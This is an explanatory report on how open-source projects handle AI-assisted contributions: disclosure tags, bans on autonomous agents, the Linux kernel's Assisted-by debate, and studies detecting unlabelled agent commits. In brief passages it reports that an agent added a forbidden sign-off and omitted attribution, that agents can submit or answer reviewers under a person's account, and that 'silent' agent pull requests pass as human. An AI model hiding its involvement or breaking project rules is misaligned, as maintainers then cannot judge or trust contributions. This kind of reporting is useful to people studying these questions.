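| Copilot completes the one line that fixes the bug, and Mara writes the tests | Unclear | Probably not required | Unclear | Not required | Required |
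| Claude Code proposes a plan, and Mara writes every line | Recommended if useful | Probably not required | Probably required | Required | Required |

All five policies agree on the first case. In the second, the answer depends on whether "significant" refers to the amount of code or to its importance. Copilot wrote one line out of perhaps thirty, but the fix doesn't work without it. Mara could leave out the label in good faith, and a colleague could honestly think she should have added it.

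In the third case, no generated code enters the project, so a rule about generated content does not apply. But the second maintainer may most want to know about this case, because if Claude Code chose the approach, Mara may never have thought about the programs that rely on the old behaviour. Similarly, in the experience of Linebender's maintainers, contributors who read code after an agent wrote it overestimate how well they understand it when the agent took much of the initiative.

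Fedora requires disclosure only for material taken from a tool "without changes". If Claude Code wrote the whole patch and Mara then renamed a variable in every line, she could argue that she had taken nothing unchanged and that disclosure was therefore only recommended.

A rule that covers any use avoids these arguments, but the resulting labels can be uninformative. Ghostty's rule requires disclosure whether AI corrected the spelling of a comment or an agent wrote the whole pull request, so contributors must also state the extent of AI use. When Ghostty's founder, Mitchell Hashimoto, posted the stricter policy in January 2026, one user suggested that naming the model might be more helpful than naming the tool, because some tools work with several models.

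The thresholds also affect what a missing label means. If an outside contribution to Ghostty has no label, the contributor either used no AI or broke the rule, whereas an unlabelled contribution to LLVM may have involved a good deal of AI help. According to SpecStory's *Mitchell Hashimoto on the AI-Assisted Future of Open Source*, an interview in a software vendor's newsletter, about half of Ghostty's pull requests carried a disclosure within weeks of its first rule. Nobody knows how many of the other pull requests involved undisclosed AI use. Linebender asks contributors not to declare their work free of AI unless someone asks, because nobody can verify such a statement.

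### Contributions that nobody has read

In the sample that Hora and Robbes examined, 88 projects required a human in the loop and 60 required disclosure. RedMonk found that only a handful of policies address autonomous agents directly. One of these, from the charting library Matplotlib, bans bots and agents from posting AI-generated content. Other policies can rule out autonomous contributions without mentioning agents, by requiring a human to read the code before submitting it.

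Projects disagree about what the human contributor has to do. LLVM requires contributors to read and review everything a model has generated before asking anyone else to look at it. It also bans agents that act in the project's online spaces without human approval, and gives as an example the @claude agent, which people can call on in GitHub discussions.

OpenInfra refuses "purely autonomous submissions with no identifiable accountable human", on the grounds that nobody could then maintain the work or follow up on problems. It also generally expects a person to submit the work, so that they can review it first.

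BeeWare, a set of tools for building Python applications, has a more permissive *ai policy*. It allows an agent to open a pull request or post a review as long as a person takes responsibility for the content. But it does not allow the agent to converse with other participants, because people who spend time on a review expect the same commitment in return.

Suppose Mara's agent opens a pull request with the date fix while she is asleep. LLVM and uv would refuse it. BeeWare could accept it, provided Mara answered the second maintainer's questions herself the next morning. OpenInfra's wording can be read either way, since Mara is identifiable and accountable but had no chance to read the patch before the agent submitted it.

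LLVM and OpenInfra both allow some automation. LLVM makes one exception, for the Bazel-fixer bot, which uses language models among other tools to maintain a particular set of build files. The project's council approved the bot in advance. OpenInfra allows documented automated processes, such as release tools and translation updates, if named people or a team manage them. Like the older dependency-update bots, these programs do a narrow task that the project already knows about.

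Some maintainers address agents as well as their users. Terraform, a tool for managing computer infrastructure, includes the words "If you are an LLM agent" in its guidelines and asks for a note in the pull request's title. An agent that reads the guidelines could label its own work even if its user never thought to.

A ban on autonomous contributions is harder to enforce than to write. The maintainers of rust-analyzer close any pull request they believe an agent created autonomously, but an agent using a contributor's access token appears on GitHub as that contributor. A bot account would make the agent visible and its pull requests easy to refuse. The ban therefore gives anyone who wants an agent's change accepted a reason to submit it under a personal account.

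### Why some projects refuse AI code

QEMU is a program that imitates a computer's hardware in software. Its developers have set out the copyright argument for a ban in detail, basing it on the sign-off. They reasoned that a contributor has to understand a patch's copyright and licence status to certify it honestly, and that the law on AI output was too unsettled for anyone to do so. Training data often includes material under restrictive terms. Even if all of it were open source, some of the licences would be incompatible with QEMU's. The developers could not see how a contributor could certify the output as permitted use of earlier work or as code received from someone else who had certified it.

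They therefore declined any contribution they knew or suspected contained AI-generated content. Contributors could still use AI for research or debugging as long as none of its output ended up in the patch. In *docs*, Berrangé defended this as a policy for early days, when it was best to "start strict and safe, then relax".

The argument doesn't account for partial authorship. Mara could certify that she was a partial author of a patch she had directed and corrected. The stronger reason for the ban is the risk that the model copied someone else's code.

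Bonzini (2026), in *docs/devel*, proposed in May to relax it. He argued that projects that accept AI-assisted code had not run into serious legal trouble so far, and that companies such as Red Hat had judged the risk acceptable. But a community of individual developers lacks a company's legal backing, and even an unfounded dispute would distract it for a long time. So he proposed to allow AI only where the project could easily remove copied code later:

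- mechanical changes across many places
- bug fixes of up to 20 lines, not counting tests
- documentation and code comments
- tests

Anything larger would need a maintainer's prior agreement, so Mara would need permission for a fix that changed 26 lines of the date parser.

Peter Maydell, another QEMU developer, objected to letting individual maintainers give that permission. He argued that if the project wants to limit the damage from copied code, it should apply the limit everywhere. Leaving the decision to maintainers would make sense, he said, if the only concern were how much work they take on. Michael Tsirkin answered that a maintainer might be able to tell when code is so specific to QEMU that accidental copying is very unlikely. Maydell was also unenthusiastic about AI-written documentation, because only human readers can catch its mistakes, whereas code must at least compile and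 pass tests. The developers were still debating the proposal at the end of May.

RedMonk's survey lists QEMU, the Linux distribution Gentoo and the operating system NetBSD among the projects that adopted early bans. These bans were concentrated in low-level system software, a pattern RedMonk links to a shortage of reviewers' time. Bans have since spread to desktop programs such as the image editor GIMP, to game engines, and to Forgejo, the software behind some code-hosting sites. RedMonk concludes that most policies in the survey put code quality and the burden on reviewers ahead of copyright, though it admits others might dispute this reading.

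The bans that Hora and Robbes quote fit that interpretation. The maintainers of Immich, a photo library, ask people not to open pull requests generated by a language model, because such code tends to need many rounds of correction. Mastodon's developers instead cite the importance of genuine human interaction in their work.

LLVM's developers had the same complaint as Immich's but chose not to ban AI. *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions* explains that they managed without a formal rule until nuisance contributions increased during 2025. They now call a change "extractive" if it takes more work to review than it is worth to the project. They forbid AI tools altogether only for fixing issues they have set aside for newcomers to learn on.

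### Why others ask for nothing

Hora and Robbes list four projects that do not require disclosure. The developers of the database ClickHouse regard AI as a normal tool, like a code editor or a keyboard, and invite contributors to describe how they used it if they wish. Because goose is itself an AI agent, its maintainers assume that contributors use AI, writing that "it would be odd if you had not". The testing tool Cypress neither restricts AI use nor requires contributors to disclose it. ZeroClaw is a doubtful fourth example, because its maintainers write only that contributors need not declare the ratio of AI-written to human-written lines, which leaves open whether they must mention AI at all.

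ClickHouse's comparison of AI tools to keyboards works if reviewers judge each change entirely by the code, but an AI tool, unlike a keyboard, can choose how to fix a bug. Bonzini's proposal for QEMU points out that reviewers can no longer assume that the person who submitted a patch has thought through every line. For goose, a label that applied to almost every contribution would not help reviewers decide which ones to read more closely.

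A few projects invite disclosure but don't require it. The *Policy for LLM (AI) Use* of web-platform-tests, a shared collection of tests for web browsers, encourages authors to describe how they used a language model if it was "a significant input" to a commit. The word "significant" is vague, but this does less harm than it would in a mandatory policy because nobody breaks a rule by interpreting it differently.

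### A record that software can read

In 2026, the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free-software projects, recommended much fuller records. Help Net Security's *Best practices for AI in open-source work* summarises its 14 recommendations. The Conservancy calls disclosure a moral imperative and wants the commit log to record the AI system's name, its version and what it did, in a machine-readable format. It also wants projects to restrict generated contributions to designated areas if no human has vetted them.

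Existing labels usually contain only part of this information. Apache's Generated-by names the tool but does not describe its role. For QEMU, Bonzini proposed a trailer called AI-used-for, which would describe the role with values such as "tests" or "code (refactoring)" but would not have to name the product. Mara's commit describes the tool's role only in a paragraph of prose, which a program searching thousands of commits for AI-written tests could easily miss.

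The recommendations are voluntary, and the Conservancy does not expect every project to welcome AI. One of its first recommendations is to support contributors who reject AI tools. It also asks projects with a zero-tolerance policy to treat people who submit AI-assisted work as courteously as anyone else who submits an inadequate first patch.

The Conservancy also advises contributors to keep their prompts and exchanges with the AI and archive them with the source code. Bonzini would leave this optional, because a prompt such as "write testcases for the new functions" does not help a reviewer. The archive could also expose private material. If Mara's agent had opened her private repository during the session, the full record might contain her unreleased code and passwords, so she would have to check it before publishing it with the date library.

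## Why did the Linux kernel introduce an AI tag and then decide to drop it?

In early 2026, the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, began asking contributors to record AI help in a fixed format. By October, senior kernel developers had agreed to drop the format. Kernel developers debate such rules on public mailing lists, so the reasons on both sides are easy to find.

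Kernel developers also use email instead of pull requests. A contributor emails a patch, or a series of patches with an introductory message called a cover letter. The maintainer of the relevant part of the kernel, such as networking, questions the contributor, adds a sign-off and passes the patch on towards Linus Torvalds. Torvalds created Linux and makes the final decision on what goes in. The commit message, or changelog, becomes part of the project's permanent history, while the cover letter usually stays in the mailing-list archive.

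### The proposals of 2025

In June 2025 the kernel developer Sasha Levin told a conference that he had used a language model to write a kernel patch. This surprised the maintainer who had accepted the patch, according to *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development* (Corbet, 2025). Jonathan Corbet maintains the kernel's documentation and writes for LWN, a Linux development news site.

David Alan Gilbert soon suggested a Generated-by tag for any tool that had created a patch, including older tools such as Coccinelle, which makes scripted edits across many files. Levin wanted to reuse Co-developed-by, an existing tag for co-authors, without the sign-off that normally goes with it. Others thought a new tag, Assisted-by, would fit better.

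Some developers did not want a tag at all. Konstantin Ryabitsev thought the information belonged in the cover letter, where contributors already described their tools. Jakub Kicinski, a networking maintainer, argued that the information mattered only during review, so putting it in the permanent history was free advertising. Kees Cook first agreed that it should stay out of the tags, then accepted that the project might one day need to find every patch a particular tool had created.

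Vlastimil Babka and Lorenzo Stoakes objected that the project had not yet decided whether to accept such patches. Cook replied that nobody could enforce a ban. Mark Brown expected people to use the tools whatever the rules were, and saw some value in encouraging them to be open about it.

The developers also failed to agree on a threshold for disclosure. Steve Rostedt suggested that contributors should disclose AI use if the AI had created "any algorithm" for them. That threshold would cover the date fix if Claude Code had planned it, even if Mara had written every line.

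### The original format

About 30 kernel developers discussed the question in Tokyo in December 2025 at the Maintainers Summit, an annual invitation-only meeting. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that attendees wanted humans to take responsibility for every patch and contributors to disclose their tools, and did not welcome purely machine-generated submissions. Levin promised to write this down but did not commit to enforcing it.

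He posted the text later that month as *[PATCH v2] docs*. Corbet said he would apply it "if nobody screams", and nobody did. The document came out with Linux 7.0 as the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*. It forbids AI agents to add a Signed-off-by line, because only a human can certify the origin of the code. The human submitter must review all generated code and take full responsibility for it. Contributors should also add a tag in this format:

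```
Assisted-by: AGENT_NAME:MODEL_VERSION [TOOL1] [TOOL2]
```

The last two fields are for specialised analysis programs such as Coccinelle. Contributors do not list ordinary tools such as compilers and editors.

A later addition to the kernel's guide for contributors, *[PATCH] docs*, changed "should" to "need to" and warned that leaving out the tag "may impede the acceptance of your work". But in March 2026, Van Assche (2026) complained in a reply to Levin's patch that the new tag triggered a warning from checkpatch, the project's own script for finding formatting mistakes.

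### From a named model to "LLM"

On 1 July, Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH RFC] coding-assistants*, asked why the project needed to know which assistant a contributor had used. Christian Brauner, a senior kernel developer, complained that the project's history had become a free advertising platform for AI companies and that most people outside the core group ignored the rule. He would have preferred to end disclosure completely, but as a compromise he proposed the wording "Assisted-by: LLM", so that reviewers would still know to take extra care.

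In his reply to Brauner (2026), Corbet recalled two reasons for naming the model. If a court ruled against a particular model over copyright, the project could find the commits that model might have tainted. If a model proved prone to a certain kind of security flaw, developers could look for that flaw in its commits. He would not guess whether either use would ever matter.

Both uses depend on how many contributors name the model, but an incomplete record is a bigger problem for copyright than for fixing flaws. Suppose people used one model for 1,000 patches and tagged 300 of them. Developers who check those 300 for a known flaw can fix whatever they find, which makes the kernel safer even if they never identify the other 700. After a copyright ruling, developers could replace the 300, but up to 700 suspect patches would remain and the project would have no list of them.

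The next day Jeff Layton of Red Hat posted a patch to remove the requirement. He argued that not everyone followed it, that it advertised proprietary products, and that nobody had explained what the information was for. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, opposed the patch. According to a later message in the thread that quotes him, he did not care about the model's name and wanted only a "signal" that someone had used a language model, so that he could review the patch accordingly. He said the tag was already useful for many patches in his parts of the kernel. If he suspected that someone had left it out, he could ask, and anyone who lied would be responsible for the lie.

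Theodore Ts'o added a practical objection to naming the model. In a message quoted in Carvalho Chehab's reply (2026), he wrote that some developers were testing unreleased products whose names might not be public.

Other developers wanted to know how contributors had used the model. Jori Koolstra, quoted in another reply by Stoakes (2026), argued that this could affect how a reviewer approached the patch. In a reply to Brauner (2026), Hellwig pointed out that people who use Coccinelle already put the script in the commit message. A reviewer can run that script again and get the same edit, but the same prompt may not produce the same patch twice. Replying to the revised patch, Ryabitsev (2026) suggested listing the tasks in the tag and reported that it was easy to teach an agent to do so.

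If Mara had sent the kernel a fix that Claude Code had planned, written and tested, her label would have depended on the date and on whose proposal the project had adopted:

| Version of the rule | Mara's label | What a later reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Linux 7.0 | `Assisted-by: Claude:claude-opus-5.5` | The tool and the model |
| Ryabitsev's suggestion, not adopted | `Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]` | What the model did |
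| From August 2026 | `Assisted-by: LLM` | That some language model helped |
| After the proposed removal | A sentence in the changelog or cover letter | Whatever Mara chooses to explain |

Corbet was reluctant to set policy alone. When he reposted Brauner's change on 22 July, in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* (2026), he asked for signs of consensus. He also said that at least one maintainer was deleting Assisted-by tags from patches before applying them, so some patches without a tag came from people who had followed the rule. Torvalds merged the change on 20 August, during work on Linux 7.3, according to the kernel's commit log.

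The shorter tag could no longer serve either purpose Corbet had recalled, because both required the model's name. It could still give Kroah-Hartman his signal, but only if contributors added it.

### How many patches carried the tag?

LWN counted 31 commits with an Assisted-by tag in Linux 7.0, the release that introduced the rule. By 1 July, Corbet had found 706 in the first test version of Linux 7.2, about 5 per cent of the total. For Linux 7.3, LWN counted 1,884 tagged commits up to the seventh test version, according to Linux Stans (2026), a Linux news site. That was 10.2 per cent of 18,533 commits, excluding those that only merge branches.

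The tag was therefore becoming more common when the maintainers decided to drop it. More people may have been following the rule, or the same fraction may have been following it while AI use grew. The counts don't show which, because nobody knows how many patches should have had the tag.

Dave Airlie, who maintains the graphics drivers, guessed at the 2026 Summit that about 90 per cent of contributors now use language models. Because his figure is a share of people rather than patches, it can't be combined with the 10 per cent of patches that had a tag to conclude that only about one in nine patches that needed a tag had one.

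Suppose ten contributors each send ten patches, and nine of them use language models. If each of the nine used a model for only one patch and tagged it, 9 per cent of all patches would be tagged and everyone would have followed the rule. If the nine used models for all their patches but tagged only one each, 9 per cent would still be tagged, but nine in ten of the required tags would be missing. Airlie's guess fits both cases. It may also include people who ask a model to explain old code and then write their patches unaided.

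When Kicinski sent Torvalds the networking changes for 7.3, he wrote that a third to a half of the new-development patches seemed to be "AI-driven low priority fixes, cleanups and clarifications". If the same were true of the whole kernel, and all such patches needed a tag, 20 to 30 per cent of kernel patches would have had one. This rough calculation relies on one maintainer's impression of one part of the kernel, and it leaves out any AI-assisted work that did not look like low-priority cleanup. Still, it supports LWN's view that the real share of AI-assisted work was well above 10 per cent.

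Linux Stans reports that some contributors had never read the rule and that others knew it but kept quiet, partly because they feared a backlash against people who use language models. Agents may also have caused some of the violations. Phoronix's *Linux Kernel Developers Consider Adding AGENTS.md To Help Guide AI/LLM Agents* reports that Levin tested two agents on the kernel's code. One added a sign-off, which the rules forbid, and its own attribution tag, while the other added no attribution. Both followed the rules after he added AGENTS.md, a file that coding agents look for, with a link to the kernel's instructions. The test was very small, but a contributor who relied on either agent could have broken the rule without noticing. Some developers objected to the file because agents would have to read a lot of documentation, at a cost to whoever was paying for the model.

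### The decision to drop it

The maintainers met again in Prague on 8 October 2026 and agreed to deprecate the tag. According to Linux Stans, which relays LWN's report of the meeting, Corbet repeated his July view that the project should either enforce the rule or drop it. Few maintainers had been asking submitters about AI use. The low numbers are therefore evidence of what happens to a labelling rule that hardly anyone enforces, but not of how contributors would have responded if maintainers had regularly sent patches back.

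Torvalds thought many people were ashamed to admit using the tools, and worried that a compulsory tag might discourage people from using them. Shuah Khan still found the tag useful. Thomas Gleixner half-joked that the kernel needed a Not-assisted-by tag instead, and Arnd Bergmann said he would find one useful for deciding whom to spend time helping.

Levin posted a patch the next day to remove the tag from the documentation. Kroah-Hartman, who had defended the tag in July, now supported removing it, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026). The revised patch also removes checkpatch's support for the tag. On 15 October, Hackaday's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026) described the change as almost certain to go ahead. Linuxiac reported that nobody had merged the patch by 16 October, so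 the written rule was still in place.

Laurent Pinchart, who runs a company that works on the kernel, objected to removing the tag without requiring disclosure in some other form. He feared that submitters would resist when a maintainer asked about AI. He also argued that a rule is worth having even if some people break it, because contributors learn from it what the project wants. The kernel project has always had people who ignore its rules, he said, and has always rejected their work.

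Torvalds replied on 13 October that by the same logic the project should forbid compilers and make people write in assembler, a language close to the processor's instructions, to prove they understood the machine. He called it "idiotic" to tell people not to use AI for particular tasks. He expected people to understand what they were doing, whatever tools they used.

According to both news sites, Pinchart wanted people to disclose their tools, while most of Torvalds's reply was about forbidding the tools. His broader point counts against labels, since a contributor may understand an agent's patch or misunderstand one they typed themselves. But the comparison with compilers has the same weakness as ClickHouse's comparison with keyboards, because an agent, unlike a compiler or keyboard, may have chosen the solution. Although a label doesn't show whether the contributor understands the patch,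 it can give the reviewer a reason to ask.

Torvalds discloses his use of AI. Two days before his reply, a series of patches written with Claude Code had appeared in his repository, in a branch whose name ended in "with-llm". He explained in the description that, under his direction, the assistant had produced the code, the test programs, the review and the first draft of the text, which is more detail than either version of the tag would have given.

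### What contributors must still explain

Levin's patch leaves a second kernel document, *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* (generated-content.rst), unchanged. The guidelines say that reviewers' time is scarce, and give this as the reason for wanting to know which parts of a contribution came from people and which from tools. Contributors should be open about the origin of their work in cover letters and changelogs, where they can say which tools they used and what input they gave them. If one prompt or a few short ones produced most of the code, they should include the prompts. Anyone unsure whether the guidelines apply should assume that they do.

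Pinchart's reply to Layton (2026) had pointed out in July that this request would still apply without the tag. The Summit also suggested explaining in the cover letter how a patch came about, much as Ryabitsev had a year earlier. This suits Kicinski's view that the information matters only during review. It is less useful to someone investigating a flaw years later, because the downloaded history usually doesn't include the cover letter. An explanation in the changelog would remain in that history.

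The ban on agents' sign-offs also remains. The later version of *AI Coding Assistants* adds a procedure for using AI to find and fix bugs. The assistant should try to reproduce the bug, write and test a fix, and state anything it could not check. It must then leave the result for a person to review and "must never send anything itself". So the kernel's developers are dropping the label for AI assistance but still refuse autonomous contributions.

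### Which arguments apply to smaller projects?

Any project can easily address Brauner's complaint about advertising by leaving out the product's name, if its maintainers accept that they won't be able to trace a particular model's work. Layton's question about purpose also applies to every project. Mara and her colleague need the model's name in the commit message only if they want to trace its work later.

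Dishonesty is at least as much of a problem in a small project. When the kernel maintainers were finishing the original document in January, Torvalds remarked that people who send low-quality AI patches do not label them. If reviewers then treat labelled patches with more suspicion, they penalise the contributors who told the truth. But Pinchart's defence of imperfect rules may be stronger in a small project, where two people can agree to ask every newcomer the same question, whereas the kernel would have needed hundreds of maintainers to do so.

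Torvalds's alternative is harder to copy. He can ask contributors to understand their patches and ignore which tools they used, partly because a kernel patch usually has to get past a specialist who can question its author, and a named person has to sign it off. The networking maintainers also have a budget from Meta to run several AI models over each patch, though Kicinski wrote that they were still "completely overwhelmed". Mara's library has one reviewer, who has no such budget and may know less about date formats than the agent. When she asks the contributor questions on GitHub, the agent may answer them through the contributor's account.

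The kernel also has enough contributors to turn some away. Nearly 800 people contributed for the first time during the 7.3 cycle, and Torvalds told the Summit that it was time to make contributing harder for newcomers and to give low priority to patches from people who did not know the kernel. A library with two maintainers may depend on useful fixes from strangers, so asking how they made those fixes does the project much less harm than making it harder for everyone to contribute.

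## Can agent contributions be recognised when nobody labels them?

The kernel's developers could count the patches with an AI tag, about 10 per cent in a recent release, but not the patches that should have had one and didn't. Researchers have tried to find unlabelled agent work by searching for traces that coding agents leave in accounts, commits and files, or by training a program to recognise how agents write. Searching for traces finds a lot of agent work that an account name doesn't reveal. Trained programs can tell well-known agents apart, but they are much less reliable at telling an agent from a person, which is what a maintainer would need.

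### Counting pull requests by their traces

*AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes a collection of 932,791 pull requests by five agents: OpenAI's Codex, GitHub's Copilot agent, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. The collection spans 116,211 GitHub repositories and ends on 1 August 2025. A more detailed subset covers 33,596 pull requests in repositories with more than 100 stars.

*The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) lists the searches used for the first version of the collection, one per agent. A pull request counts as Codex's if its branch name starts with "codex/". Copilot and Cursor have similar prefixes, and for Copilot the researchers also check the account name. Devin opens pull requests from its own bot account. For Claude Code, they search the pull request's text for "Co-Authored-By: Claude".

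These searches miss agents that work under a person's name and leave no such text. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) notes that some agents submit pull requests as the user who started them. Suppose Mara opens the pull request for her date fix herself. Her commit credits Claude as co-author, but the search won't find the pull request if its description doesn't repeat that line.

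AIDev also contains pull requests labelled as human, for comparison. Li and colleagues drew them from popular repositories after excluding any pull requests they had identified as agents' work. The label means only that their searches found no agent, so Mara's pull request could have been labelled human if it had been in one of those repositories.

### A census of 180 million repositories

Khosravani and Mockus searched commits instead of pull requests. They used World of Code, an index of more than 180 million public repositories on GitHub, GitLab and other platforms, as it stood in December 2024, October 2025 and April 2026. They combined four signals:

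- an agent's own account as the author of a commit
- text in the commit message, such as a trailer crediting Claude
- a tool's name after a person's name in the author field, as the coding tool Aider adds it
- a configuration file for an agent, such as CLAUDE.md, in the project

Any one of these signals, used alone, can miss nearly all of an agent's work. By October 2025 the combined search had found 850,157 commits involving Claude Code, but searching for its bot account alone found only 28,154 of them (3.3 per cent). Only four projects in the December 2024 index contained a configuration file for Aider, yet searching author names found 25,215 commits by 355 developers. For Cursor, there were configuration files in 28,909 projects but no identifiable commits.

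A configuration file shows that someone prepared a project for an agent, but not who wrote a particular commit. Of the 21,078 projects with a Claude configuration file in the April 2026 index, 63.6 per cent also had a commit with a visible Claude signature. The others may have used Claude without a visible signature, or may not have used it.

Between December 2025 and April 2026, 315,426 projects had at least one commit that Khosravani and Mockus could attribute to an agent. In those projects, the agents' share of all commits, excluding those by conventional bots, rose from 1.6 per cent in December to 6.7 per cent in March. The visible share across all public code must be lower, because these figures leave out projects where they found no agent commits.

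They also estimate that agents made more than 320,000 commits a month at their peak. This figure is rough. For four of the eight agents they compare, the totals for October 2025 and April 2026 differ by no more than 4 per cent, even though the totals cover periods of different lengths. They don't explain why. The April comparison also leaves out GitHub's Copilot agent, which had the most commits in October.

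Their comparison with AIDev shows how much the answer depends on where researchers look:

| Agent | Pull requests in AIDev | Commits found by October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 814,522 | 843 |
| Copilot agent | 50,447 | 1,127,201 |
| Cursor | 32,941 | 0 |
| Devin | 29,744 | 215,998 |
| Claude Code | 5,137 | 850,157 |

Codex is by far the largest agent by pull requests but is almost absent from commits, while Claude Code is nearly the opposite. Khosravani and Mockus attribute this to how people use the tools. Codex and Cursor often work in the cloud and submit pull requests, and a squash merge then removes the agent's name from the project's history. Claude Code usually commits directly and adds its trailer to the commit message.

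For the months that AIDev covers, a search of commits found Claude Code's work in 7,102 repositories, 79 per cent of which a search of pull requests would have missed. The commit search did even worse for Codex, finding only 37 of the 84,704 repositories where AIDev had recorded Codex pull requests.

### How accurate are the traces?

A search for agent work can make two kinds of mistake. Its precision is the share of its finds that really are agent work, and its recall is the share of all agent work that it finds. Khosravani and Mockus checked precision by labelling 495 examples by hand:

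| Signal | Precision, October 2025 | Precision, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bot account | 100% | 100% |
| Commit message | 75.0% | 90.5% |
| Name in the author field | 78.9% | 86.8% |
| Configuration file | Not checked | 92.0% |

Some of the false matches were people called Claude. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) reports a better result from searching author and co-author names. The researchers checked 500 of the commits it found by hand, and all were correct matches.

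Manual checks can identify a human contributor named Claude, but they can't reliably detect when someone has added a trailer crediting an agent to code they wrote themselves. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) also notes the risk of such false trailers.

Nobody knows the recall of these searches because there is no complete list of agent commits to compare them with. The figure of 850,157 is therefore best treated as a minimum for Claude Code, allowing for false matches. The 3.3 per cent found through its bot account is a share of the commits researchers could identify, not of everything the agent wrote.

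### Agent work in pull requests that look human

In *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026) examined 349,156 pull requests that changed infrastructure code, the files from which software sets up servers and networks. They first looked for signs of agents in the account and the pull request's details, such as its description, and found 10,779 agent pull requests. They then searched every commit in the remaining pull requests, using 14 rules adapted from Khosravani and Mockus, and found another 27,842 agent pull requests.

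Barrak and colleagues call this second group "silent" agents. They outnumber the openly disclosed ones by 2.6 to 1. Excluding conventional bots, their work accounts for 12.3 per cent of the pull requests that would otherwise have passed as human. Most of this work was labelled in a sense, because a maintainer could have found the agent's name in the commit messages, although the pull request page did not make it obvious.

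Across both groups, agents opened fewer than 100 of these infrastructure pull requests per month before May 2025, and 8,057 in May 2026. Some of that increase could come from tools labelling their work better, since work without any trace still counts as human. *Agentic Much?* (2026) also classes commits as human-authored if its rules don't match them.

*Who Approved This?* (2026) could identify agent contributions without relying on markers because its researchers had transcripts of the agents' sessions at a financial technology start-up. The transcripts showed that agents had opened nearly all of the lead developer's pull requests, including ones without any marker. The other engineers used agents too, so the researchers call their remaining pull requests "unmarked" instead of human-written. A study of one start-up can't establish how common this is in open-source projects, but the lack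 of a marker there was clearly not evidence that a person had done the work.

### Telling five agents apart

Unlabelled agent contributions may still be recognisable from patterns in how they are written and structured. Ghaleb (2026), in *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, trained a program to identify which of AIDev's five agents had produced a pull request. He used 33,580 pull requests from the detailed subset and measured 53 features of each, including the length of commit messages, the number of bullet points in the description, how changes were spread across files, and the number of comments in the code. He then removed features that largely duplicated others, leaving 41.

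The best program, XGBoost, combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Ghaleb divided the data into five parts and tested the program on each part after training it on the other four. He scored it with F1, which combines precision and recall and is high only if both are high. The average F1, weighted by each agent's number of pull requests, was 97.2 per cent.

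That average overstates how well the program distinguishes between agents, because Codex had produced 65 per cent of the pull requests and answering "Codex" every time would have been right that often. The program correctly identified only 57 per cent of Claude Code's 458 pull requests and attributed most of the others to Devin.

The program also relied partly on labels, because its most important feature was the share of commit messages with more than one line, and a trailer adds a line to an otherwise short message. A second study, *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026), removed trailers, links to the tools, their standard templates and the agents' names before measuring anything. The share of multi-line messages then fell from 84 to 28 per cent for Devin and from 55 to 2 per cent for Copilot.

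The new measurements also showed that Codex stood out because its messages were so short. The first study had concluded the opposite, that Codex wrote extensive multi-line messages, because the multi-line feature was important for recognising it.

AgenTag converts a pull request's description, commit messages and added code into lists of numbers that represent their content and style, and combines these with the 41 measured features. During training, it learns to place pull requests by the same agent close together and those by different agents far apart. It assigns a new pull request to the agent whose pull requests have the nearest average position.

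| Agent | Typical habits after removing labels | F1, first study | F1, AgenTag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Very short commit messages, with a median of 35 characters | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Copilot agent | A first commit called "Initial plan" in 97% of pull requests | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Devin | Long commit messages, often with a standard prefix such as "feat:" | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Cursor | Plain descriptions with few bullet points | 0.85 | 0.78 |
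| Claude Code | Long, structured commit messages, with a median of 231 characters | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Removing the labels made little difference for the agents with the most data. AgenTag's weighted average was 0.96, but its plain average across the five agents was 0.84. A simpler, text-only version still scored 0.90 on repositories it had not seen in training.

The code was surprisingly uninformative. When Ghaleb used samples of more equal size, the text of pull requests and commits gave an F1 of 0.89, compared with 0.59 for the code alone. He tried several ways of representing the code, but none improved the results much when combined with the text.

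New agents are harder to recognise. Ghaleb left one of the five agents out of AgenTag's training, then tested it on pairs of pull requests, one from the missing agent and one from a known agent. AgenTag rated the missing agent's pull request as the worse match for the four known agents about 84 per cent of the time. Ghaleb recommends using such results to decide which pull requests need review, not to settle who wrote them.

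### Telling an agent from a person

A maintainer who suspects an unlabelled pull request usually wants to know whether an agent wrote it. The 97.2 per cent from the first study doesn't measure this, because Ghaleb trained and tested the program only on agents' pull requests. Given a patch that Mara had written by hand, the program would still have to name one of the five agents. Ghaleb nevertheless suggests that maintainers could use it to flag likely AI work.

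Ghaleb tested whether AgenTag could tell agent pull requests from human ones, training it on equal numbers of each. The human examples were the 6,618 pull requests that AIDev labels as human. AgenTag reached an F1 of 0.85 from the title and description, and 0.89 when it also had the commits, code and other features.

Part of that success could have come from differences between projects, since the human pull requests came from more popular repositories. Ghaleb repeated the description-only test with 810 repositories that contained both human and agent pull requests, and the score fell to 0.81 when the system was tested on repositories it had not trained on. This is the most useful figure for a project that wants to check new pull requests, because the project's own history probably won't be in the training data.

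Some of the human labels were also wrong. Ghaleb found explicit signs of AI use, such as a "Generated with" line, in 334 of the 6,618 pull requests (5 per cent). After he removed those signs, the system still rated 87 pull requests labelled human as more than 90 per cent likely to be an agent's. About 34 of them had originally carried such a sign, so some of the system's apparent mistakes were correct, but nobody can check the rest.

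He also read the 40 pull requests with the highest ratings. Thirty had the structured descriptions and tidy commit messages that he considers typical of agents. But many projects ask for both, so the system may misclassify a careful person who fills in a detailed template as an agent.

Because AgenTag relies mostly on prose, it may detect who described a change instead of who wrote it. It might flag Mara if she fixed the date parser by hand and asked Claude Code to write the description, but miss a fix that Claude Code wrote and she described herself. A rule like rust-analyzer's, which requires contributors to explain changes in their own words, therefore removes much of the evidence such a detector uses.

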